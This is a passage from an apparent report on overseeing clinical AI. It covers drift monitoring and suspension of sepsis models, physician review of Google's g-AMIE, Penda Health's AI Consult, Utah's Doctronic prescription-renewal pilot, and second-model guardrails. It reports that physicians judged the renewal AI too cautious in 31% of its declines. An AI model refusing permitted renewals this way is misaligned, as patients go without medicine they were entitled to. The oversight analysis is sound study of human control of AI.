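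The model's AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.793. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random survivor. The 6.4% drop exceeded Spadacini's 5% trigger for human review. That percentage understates the decline, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and the model lost about 16% of its advantage over guessing.

This test was easy because it made one artificial change to a variable the model was known to use. If the simulation changed nothing else about each patient, including the outcome, it resembled a data error as much as a pandemic. Spadacini does not report the PSI, or how often the monitors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Checking every 15 minutes means about 35,000 checks a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the hospital would have to investigate about 35 false alarms a year.

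The human controls were not tested, because no clinician had to judge whether the alarm was real, decide whether to suspend the model, or explain that decision to ward staff.

An AUC trigger would also work much more slowly on live patients than on stored records, which already contain the outcomes needed to calculate AUC. A hospital has to wait at least 48 hours to learn whether each patient died, and then needs enough deaths for a reliable estimate. By a standard approximation, it would need about 200 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in AUC from 0.847 to 0.793. A unit that admits 1,000 patients a year, 5% of whom die within that period, would take four years to record that many deaths.

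*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a "canary", such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the wait for results, but fewer patients die within five days than within 30, so the estimate is less certain. A more common event, such as transfer to intensive care, might work better on an ordinary ward.

Small numbers are an even greater problem for subgroups. Spadacini suggests an alarm when AUC differs between groups by more than 0.03. Even before the simulated drift, AUC was 0.821 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.853 for those aged 65 to 79, which would have set off the alarm. But in a group of 550 patients with 50 deaths, the margin of error for AUC is about 0.07 either way, so the presence or absence of a 0.03 gap is only weak evidence of whether performance differs between groups. Spadacini presents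 both triggers as starting points that need clinical agreement.

Real drift can be slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took an intensive care sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed about one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Regular reviews could catch such a gradual decline, but a sudden data fault needs daily checks.

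### A helpful model can look worse

Early treatment can make a true alert look false, and across a ward this can make a good model seem to be failing. Suppose the response team reaches the ward's 40 correctly flagged patients early enough to prevent 20 of them from deteriorating. The records now show 30 deteriorating patients, 20 of whom had an alert. Sensitivity seems to have fallen from 80% to 67%, and positive predictive value from 30% to 15%, although the model has not changed. A hospital that suspended any model with a sensitivity below 70% would suspend this one because its alerts had helped staff prevent deterioration.

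*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes this argument formally and warns that removing a model because its AUC has fallen can harm patients. Conversely, a harmful model can also look accurate. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, some will die for lack of treatment, and their deaths will appear to confirm its predictions. The paper also shows that a model well calibrated both before and after release is not useful for treatment decisions, because if its predictions had led to better treatment, fewer patients would have had the predicted outcome.

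*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes correcting for the effect of treatment with causal inference, a family of methods for estimating what would have happened without it. These methods depend on good records of who received which treatment and why. Clinicians can also read the notes of flagged patients who stayed well, to judge whether early treatment is a likely explanation. The more basic safeguard is to monitor deaths and late transfers to intensive care alongside the model's accuracy. If accuracy falls while patients do better, the hospital should investigate before suspending the model.

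### Sepsis models in American hospitals

The University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first case in each of four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

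Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, so the increase in alerts does not prove that the model had got worse. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients, so many of the additional alerts may have been correct. Pausing the model was still defensible, because even correct alerts can overwhelm nurses and many hospitals had designed a response for bacterial sepsis that may not suit COVID-19.

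The nurses' reports were probably about as fast as a drift monitor would have been. For the 24 hospitals combined, the population stability index (PSI) for the share of patients with an alert works out at about 0.03 two weeks after the first case and 0.10 after three weeks.

According to Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, independent testing of the model at one academic medical centre found an AUC of 0.63, well below the reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Liu notes that publishing the result did not oblige any named person, at Epic or at the hospitals, to respond by a set date.

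Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that it outperformed the original at all four health systems studied, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. False alerts remained common, and only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when each site set its cut-off to catch 60% of sepsis patients. That cut-off was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more sepsis patients than it expected. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

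The choice of measure can also make a model appear to fail. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. A hospital that approved the model on the first measure and monitored it on the second would see a sharp drop in AUC even if nothing had changed.

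Local results also differ from a vendor's in cases other than sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several Epic models had lower and more variable AUCs in outside tests than Epic reported.

### Stopping a model safely

A hospital must decide who can override one output, who can suspend the model across a unit, and who can declare it safe to use again. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to settle these questions before they introduce a tool. On the invented ward, any member of staff could report a fault, and the senior clinician on call could suspend the model without waiting for a committee. A separate group would approve the restart, because the person who stopped the model may be under pressure to restart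 it.

Suspension can be partial. In an invented example from Dennstädt and colleagues, a designated clinical lead can immediately disable a cancer system's treatment recommendations while leaving the patient data on screen. The ward could turn off alerts but keep showing heart rate and blood results. It should also hide the risk score, or staff may continue to rely on it.

To reach a safe state, the ward could observe patients every two hours instead of every four, and nurses could use a simple checklist to decide when to call the response team. The more frequent rounds double the observation work, so the hospital has to know in advance where the extra staff will come from. Someone also has to deal with alerts that were already waiting when the model stopped.

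Staff need to know quickly that the model is suspended, because a screen without alerts looks the same whether every patient is stable or the model is off. A suspension notice should replace the score everywhere the score normally appears. The nurse in charge and the response team should get a direct message, and each shift should tell the next until the model is running again.

Hospitals can come to depend on these systems. The researchers who tested Epic's second version would have liked to run both versions silently, but could not because the hospitals relied on them for patient care. A hospital in that position needs to practise working without the model before it has to do so.

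### The cost of a false alarm

Stopping a useful model can also harm patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which automatic calls to the response team were associated with fewer inpatient deaths. Liu describes a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, that monitored 590,736 patients. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Neither result proves that the alerts saved lives, since quick confirmation, for example, may be more common on well-staffed wards, but both are reasons to consider the risk of switching a model off.

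Suppose 50 patients on a ward deteriorate each day. With the model off, observation rounds find 30 of them in time. With a sound model, staff find 40. With a faulty one, they find 25, because nurses worry less about patients without an alert. Suspending the model therefore means staff find five more patients in time each day if the fault is real, and ten fewer if it is not. In this example, the hospital should suspend the model immediately only if the chance of a real fault is above two in three.

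Few drift alarms would meet that standard. If a hospital had 35 false alarms a year and two real faults, a system that shut itself down at every alarm would do so needlessly about 19 times in 20. The hospital would do better to keep the model running, add observation rounds and investigate within hours. But if the software proposes insulin doses, the hospital should stop it first and investigate afterwards, because a wrong dose can injure a patient directly and a doctor can prescribe without the software.

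### What to show before a restart

Before restarting the model, the hospital should know what went wrong and have evidence that the repair worked. That evidence should come from testing the model on the cases that failed, other past failures and cases from recent patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar combination for clinical systems in which a second AI grades the outputs. Testing on a fixed set of known failures can show whether an old fault has returned, but clinicians also need to review new cases to check that the second AI's grading is still reliable for current patients.

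The final check before a restart can follow the original launch of Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, it ran silently on live data for three months. The team corrected changes in data formats and tested the whole chain from patient record to screen. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay to check the cut-off, and agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. They had instructions to contact the treating team if a patient they were observing needed immediate help. A restart needs the same rule, because clinicians should not withhold an urgent warning to avoid affecting a test.

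Staff also do not see the alerts during a silent run, so they cannot respond to them and prevent the outcomes that the hospital uses to measure accuracy. The length of the run depends on how many patients deteriorate. To estimate sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points, the hospital needs about 250 deteriorating patients. The invented ward would have them in five days, but a hospital with one a day would need more than eight months. The smaller hospital would have to accept a less certain estimate or combine its data with data from other hospitals.

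Dennstädt and colleagues describe an imaginary cancer centre that tests its system on 100 past local cases before launch. If the system gets 90 right, its true accuracy could be from about 83% to 94%. A test this size is enough to reveal a serious fault but not a modest decline, and it will include few patients from any small subgroup.

### Committees, incidents and planned updates

The cancer centre's AI committee includes a senior oncologist, a data scientist, a lawyer and a patient advocate. Each month it reviews problems reported by staff, and each quarter it sends the hospital board a dashboard covering performance, overrides and near misses. Spadacini also suggests quarterly reviews, which are frequent enough to catch slow drift or an unusual override rate. But if the ward's laboratory fault began the day after a review, about 900 more patients would be missed before the next one. Committees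 therefore need daily monitoring and an on-call clinician who can act between meetings.

Liu proposes that hospitals and manufacturers define in advance which signals require a response. A signal could be a measure that crosses a preset limit, an update that may affect performance, or a single serious case, such as septic shock after the model raised no alert. Each signal would go to a named recipient, who would have to investigate it within a set time and record the reasons for acting or not. The proposal still needs testing, but it addresses the failure to assign responsibility in the Epic case.

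Once a fault is confirmed, the hospital also has to look for patients the fault has already affected. If the laboratory fault lasted six days, the ward would have to trace about 60 additional missed patients through the logs and decide under its incident protocol whether to tell them. The cancer centre's contract gives the vendor 48 hours to explain the cause of any high-priority incident. ECRI has also begun taking reports about AI through its existing network for reporting medical device problems, which could help hospitals find out that others have the same fault.

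Under the FDA's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026, US manufacturers must analyse the cause of a problem and review whether their correction worked. Liu points out that this process may not cover problems caused by a hospital's choice of cut-off or its way of responding to alerts. The FDA now directly regulates some sepsis software. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that its continuous sepsis monitoring product was the first of its kind to be cleared (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*).

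The FDA also allows manufacturers to seek advance approval for updates through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, so people still set the limits on an update, but before it exists. A plan for a sepsis model might permit yearly retraining on the same 17 inputs, provided that sensitivity stays above 78% and false alerts do not increase.

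A plan cannot anticipate every problem hospitals will find. If nurses discovered that the model fails after surgery and the repair needed a new input, the change would fall outside this plan. Liu says such cases may need a safety review, a revised plan or a new submission. Approval of an update also does not show that it works at a particular hospital. The cancer centre therefore delays each new version until it has the revised technical file and its data scientist has checked the validation report. Hospitals need a contract that lets them delay updates in this way, especially if the vendor runs the software remotely.

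### How many hospitals monitor, and what it costs

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they monitor it, though often not all of it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2024. Among hospitals with predictive AI built into their patient records, 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after release, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know, though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. Two-thirds had a dedicated committee or task force.

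*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but included hospitals whose models were not built into their records. In that group, 53.3% monitored most or all of their models, while 32.6% did not test most of their models locally for accuracy or bias, or monitor them after release.

These figures may be optimistic. Only about half of hospitals responded, and the survey did not check how good the monitoring was, so a hospital that looks at the number of alerts once a year could count itself as monitoring. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models for accuracy and bias. Use has also spread since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of all hospitals used AI to predict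 inpatients' risks in 2025.

Hospitals often get little help with monitoring from the product. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual and sporadic, and calls for tests that have known error rates and need few confirmed outcomes. Such tests would let a hospital choose how many false alarms to accept.

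Good figures for the cost are hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a study by Joshi and colleagues in which 21 leaders from 15 American medical centres described sepsis tools as complex and resource-intensive to introduce. Spadacini notes that the cost of the governance framework still needs measuring.

Monitoring the model and practising its suspension on the invented ward might take roughly 780 hours a year, a little under half of a full-time post, compared with roughly 2,460 hours for reviewing individual alerts. This estimate includes 416 hours for a data analyst working one day a week, 144 for monthly and quarterly meetings of a six-person committee, 200 for two clinicians' review of 50 cases a month, and 20 for two suspension drills. It excludes software and the staff needed during a real suspension.

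Much of this cost is fixed, so a hospital a tenth of the size would pay nearly as much and wait ten times as long for the same number of outcomes. Hospitals that use the same model could share an analyst and pool their data, as long as they also kept separate results for each site. ECRI has an FDA contract to develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. In November 2026 it was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable.

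## Overseeing generated text and systems that act

A risk score is a single number that the hospital can later compare with the patient's outcome. Hospitals also use large language models to draft visit notes and replies to patients, and some developers now let these systems take actions such as renewing a prescription. Drafts and actions take longer to check than a score, and the checking can use up all the time the system saves.

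### Why drafts and actions are harder to review

Suppose a language model drafts a discharge letter for the bowel surgery patient on the invented ward. The doctor will probably notice an impossible dose, but if the letter leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing on the page looks wrong. The doctor can find the omission only by remembering the allergy or opening the record. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a simulated consultation in which their system's note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer had to go back to the transcript to catch the error.

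A chain of actions makes errors harder to catch and more likely. A system might read the discharge letter, update the medicines list, cancel an old prescription, order a new one and message the patient. If it misreads the dose at the start, every later step will be consistent with the mistake, so the steps can't serve as checks on each other. The patient may also have read the message before anyone reviews the chain. And if each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about one chain in ten contains an error.

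Khan and Saeed point out that the same language model may be subject only to transparency duties when it does administrative work, but count as medical device software when it gives advice about a particular patient. A hospital should therefore notice when a note-writing tool starts to suggest treatments.

### The time balance for drafts

Let *R* be the time to read a draft, *f* the share of drafts that need fixing and *F* the time to fix one. The average time per draft is then *R* + *fF*.

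Suppose a doctor takes 90 seconds to write a reply to a patient from scratch. Reading an AI draft takes 40 seconds, and 30% of drafts need a 90-second fix. The average is then 40 + 27, or 67 seconds, which saves about a quarter of the time. If careful reading takes 70 seconds, the average rises to 97 seconds, longer than writing from scratch. With these figures, drafts save time only if the doctor reads each one in less than 63 seconds, and checking the record for omissions could easily take longer than that.

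Over 100 messages, the drafts save 38 minutes if doctors read them quickly and add 12 if they read them carefully, so careful reading takes 50 minutes longer. If ten of the drafts contain a serious error, and quick reading catches four while careful reading catches eight, each additional error caught takes about 12 minutes. Most clinics would think that worthwhile. But the drafts then no longer save time, so the clinic should keep them only if the reviewed replies are better than those doctors write themselves.

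A clinician can spend far longer checking a drafted visit note that would take eight minutes to write than a message that would take 90 seconds, and still save time. The doctor who saw the patient can also check the note from memory, at least on the same day, while a colleague who was not there has to check it against a transcript.

### Approving every output: guardrailed AMIE

Google tested this arrangement with g-AMIE, a guardrailed version of its conversational diagnostic system AMIE. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but must not diagnose or recommend treatment. It then drafts a structured note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician is in the loop because the patient receives the message only after that approval.

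The physician can do this at any time after the interview. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a chat system from the telehealth company Alan, in which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Live review can stop a bad reply sooner, but a doctor has to be available whenever a patient is typing.

In the study, actors played out 60 invented cases. Each actor repeated the same case with g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three interviewers were under the same rule against giving advice. The 20 reviewing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview.

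Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 60% of the physician time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. In the message example above, the quick reader needed 74% of the original time. The larger saving makes sense because g-AMIE replaced the interview as well as the writing. But the 60% figure compares times from two different studies, and physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's work than the human interviewers' work, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

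The drafts were good. A separate AI grader rated g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Invented or misremembered details were about as common in g-AMIE's notes (12.5%) as in the two human groups' notes (21% and 14.3%), so a draft should not have to be perfect to be worth using.

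The physicians' review had limited benefit. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that about 4 of the 60 cases had improved and 13 had worsened. They considered the final decision appropriate in half the cases. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

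Some of those edits served purposes that the ratings may not have captured, such as adding safety advice or shortening a long note. Vedadi and colleagues also note that the reviewers had no specific training in the task, and suggest that practice would improve the results. Practice might help, but most of a good draft is already correct, so edits have more chances to introduce errors than to fix them. Editing more often made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse, while it generally improved those of the human groups. The approval step still keeps a licensed physician responsible and lets them stop a dangerous message, though sixty simulated cases are too few to show how often that would happen.

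### Interrupting only for likely errors: Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In its AI Consult system, the clinician does the work and a language model checks it in the background, reversing the usual roles.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews the record so far whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red warning opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still keep the original plan.

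Timing mattered a great deal. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version that waited for clinicians to ask for feedback reached only about 60% of visits.

Penda, working with OpenAI, randomly gave the tool to about half its clinicians in early 2025 and compared nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each visit came from. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The reduction in treatment errors amounts to one fewer error for about every 14 visits.

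The warnings helped only when clinicians acted on them. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the model ran silently. Penda then coached clinicians, told them how they ranked against their colleagues and appointed enthusiasts in each clinic. The share then fell to 20%. Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings is risky, though, because it also rewards those who give in to a wrong warning.

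Under this arrangement, nobody reviews what the model rates as safe. The table shows how often the physicians found an error for each final colour the model assigned.

| Final colour | Diagnosis wrong | Treatment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours sort visits by risk, but a third of the treatments with a green tick still contained an error, and clinicians prone to automation bias may take the tick as approval. The colours were uninformative for the choice of tests, where error rates were about 30% whichever colour appeared. Pairs of physicians agreed only moderately better than chance on what counted as an error, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion.

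Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the average visit lengthened by the same amount, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though the tool also prevented errors in diagnosis and history-taking in that time. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the extra time would total roughly 23,000 hours.

It is unclear whether patients benefited. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. The physicians judged care from the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in documentation rather than in care.

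Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, none of which described harm caused by the model's advice. In three reports from the AI group, the model had given advice that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. One concerned an infant who died after the model issued several red warnings about breathing and oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when warnings did not reliably appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. For such a tool, testing that warnings appear on screen is as necessary as testing the model.

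### Acting within a narrow licence: Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah waived some of its rules for 12 months so that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions. Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it and it is on an approved list of about 190 drugs. The system may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

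The system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and new illnesses. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician.

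Doctronic plans to reduce human review of its AI prescription renewals in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in the first phase.

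Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. When the system declined to renew on clinical grounds, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

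The 97% agreement rate is biased in the system's favor because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had objected, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. Nobody checked whether the first physician had approved some renewals too readily. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they relied on information the AI had gathered. The state has since begun an independent review.

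If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250 patients in the first phase, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more of the cases where it was too cautious. That would help patients who need their medicine, but changing the cut-off should restart the count of reviews, because the first 250 tested a stricter system.

The early safety record is reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, lists no serious incidents. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

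In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the pilot's five-member oversight board includes no doctors. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission, which some experts believe they need.

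The most useful criticism concerns missing information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that a record of dispensed medicines omits recent blood tests, blood pressure and new diagnoses, and may show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped it. It adds that this matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring records could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills from dispensing history alone. These points are reasonable, but the office also relied on a physician reviewing every renewal, and that review ends with the first phase. The decision about health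 records therefore needs revisiting before the second phase begins.

The memorandum also tightened the drug list. The list was supposed to exclude medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the office now wanted current laboratory results on file for some blood thinners and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. It asked Doctronic to delete a term saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying a cap on damages that could be as low as $200.

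Utah has since widened the experiment. By October, it included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### Limits on actions and approval before irreversible steps

A limit on permitted actions works best when separate software enforces it, because a language model may not follow an instruction. Vedadi and colleagues consider instructions alone insufficient, since patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. For prescriptions, the ordering software can reject any drug not on a permitted list, whatever the model writes. Such a limit takes no clinician time per case, but it can't ensure that a permitted drug suits the patient.

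The hospital can then sort the permitted actions by how easily someone can undo them. Saving a draft is easy to reverse, and cancelling an appointment is reversible until another patient takes the slot. Nobody can take back a message that a patient has read or a dose that a nurse has given. A person should approve irreversible actions beforehand, while the system performs the others and records them in the decision log.

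Requiring approval only for irreversible steps also takes less time than requiring it for every step. If a chain has ten steps and each approval takes 20 seconds, a clinician spends 200 seconds approving all of them, but only 40 if just two are irreversible. The approval screen should show the exact action and its source, such as "send this dose to this pharmacy" beside the original prescription. A request to approve "the medication update" would hide the detail that the clinician needs to check.

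Some steps can be reversed individually but not in combination. Removing an old prescription does little harm if the new one arrives the same day, but the patient may go without medicine if the chain of steps stops halfway. Each chain therefore needs a safe state to fall back on if it is interrupted. For example, the old prescription can stay active until the pharmacy confirms the new one.

### Sampling

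When a system acts without prior approval, people can review a sample of its decisions. Suppose it renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, of which five are harmful. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If reviewers recognize 60% of the harmful renewals they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to 27%, so in most months the review would find none.

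Reviewers can do better by concentrating on risky cases. If 50 of the renewals are for blood thinners and four of the five harmful ones are among them, reviewers who check all 50 will see all four. The other 50 reviews can go to a random sample of the rest, to look for unexpected problems. With the same 100 reviews, reviewers would see about eight times as many harmful renewals.

If reviewers check a sampled renewal before the pharmacy receives it, they can protect that patient. If they check it a week later, they mainly learn about the system, and the hospital needs a way to contact the patient quickly when they find an error. News From The States reports that the office can modify or cancel Utah's pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. However, a small sample may take many months to show that the pilot has missed them.

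### A second model as first reviewer

Another AI model can check every output, which is impractical for people. In g-AMIE, a separate "guardrail" model reads each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual medical advice, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts. Independent raters found no reply that definitely contained such advice, though they had doubts about some. Even on this fairly narrow task, three people who labelled earlier conversations for medical advice agreed only 80% of the time.

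The main danger is that both models make the same mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and the second model catches 80% of the errors it does not share and none of those it does. If it shares no errors, it catches 40 and misses 10. If it shares 40% of them, perhaps because both models misread the same abbreviation, it catches 24 and misses 26. If it also flags 5% of the correct drafts, clinicians have about 72 drafts to review. At 97 seconds each, that takes about two hours, compared with 27 hours for reading all 1,000 carefully, but clinicians may never open the 26 drafts with missed errors.

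The Penda study gives a reason to take shared errors seriously. The tool appeared to reduce treatment errors by 13% when physicians graded the records and by 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded them. Korom and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because a language model had already shaped the notes, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model scores highly. But GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, so Korom and colleagues see a use for AI grading if physicians confirm it on a subset of cases.

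A hospital can reduce the overlap by choosing a second model from another developer, though models trained on similar text may still share errors. Giving the second model different information probably helps more. For example, it can detect a missing allergy if it first lists the allergies in the record and then looks for them in the draft, but not if it sees only the draft. Ordinary software can check doses, dates and patient names by fixed rules, which do not share a language model's misreadings. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the drafts that the second model passed. In the example with shared errors, a sample of 200 would contain five or six drafts with errors, enough to show that the second model was missing far too many.

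## Whether human control preserves the value of automation

Every control described so far takes staff time, delays some decisions or spoils some correct outputs. Spadacini still expects people to be able to set limits on automated assistance without diminishing it. For that to happen, the controls have to give back at least as much as they take. The reasoning behind the claim has four premises and a conclusion:

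1. Automated assistance brings gains over care without it.
2. The system also makes errors, and people can detect them.
3. People with enough authority and information will correct enough of those errors.
4. Correcting them costs less than it saves.
5. Human control therefore limits the system without reducing its value.

Testing the conclusion requires three results from the same task: the performance of clinicians alone, the system alone, and the two together. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that clinical practice needs only the comparison between physicians with AI and physicians without it, which also fits the legal demand for oversight. That comparison can test the first premise but not the conclusion, because human review could lose half of the system's value and still produce better results than unaided clinicians.

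### Gains over unaided care

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies. Clinicians had 79% sensitivity and 87% specificity with AI, compared with 66% and 82% without it, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The gain was clearer in the trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, where the eight pathologists had 2.31 times the odds of a correct diagnosis when they saw the AI's prediction.

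The first premise is well supported for accuracy but much less so for patients' health. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits for clinicians working with AI, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task. MASAI is an exception because it counted interval cancers. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), which introduces a review of influential studies from 2025, also distinguishes strong results in narrow tests from better care in practice.

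### Errors that a clinician can recognise

Clinicians are most likely to notice a system's error in a case that they would have got right alone. The number of such cases depends on how often the clinicians and the system make errors on the same patients. Suppose that in 1,000 cases clinicians working alone make 100 errors and the system makes 50. If the errors are independent, clinicians would also get about 5 of the system's 50 cases wrong, and would get the other 45 right. But if the same cases are difficult for both, they might share 30 errors, leaving only 20 that clinicians would get right. To catch more than 40% of the system's errors, reviewers would then need something besides their own judgment, such as a warning about old laboratory results.

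*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes testing unaided clinicians and a fixed version of a language model on a hospital's own cases, then counting all four combinations of right and wrong answers. As of October 2026, no such count appeared to exist for any hospital using a language model. A hospital could collect the data during a silent trial. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Some of these studies simulated the AI, so its errors may not resemble those of a real product.

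### One thousand cases

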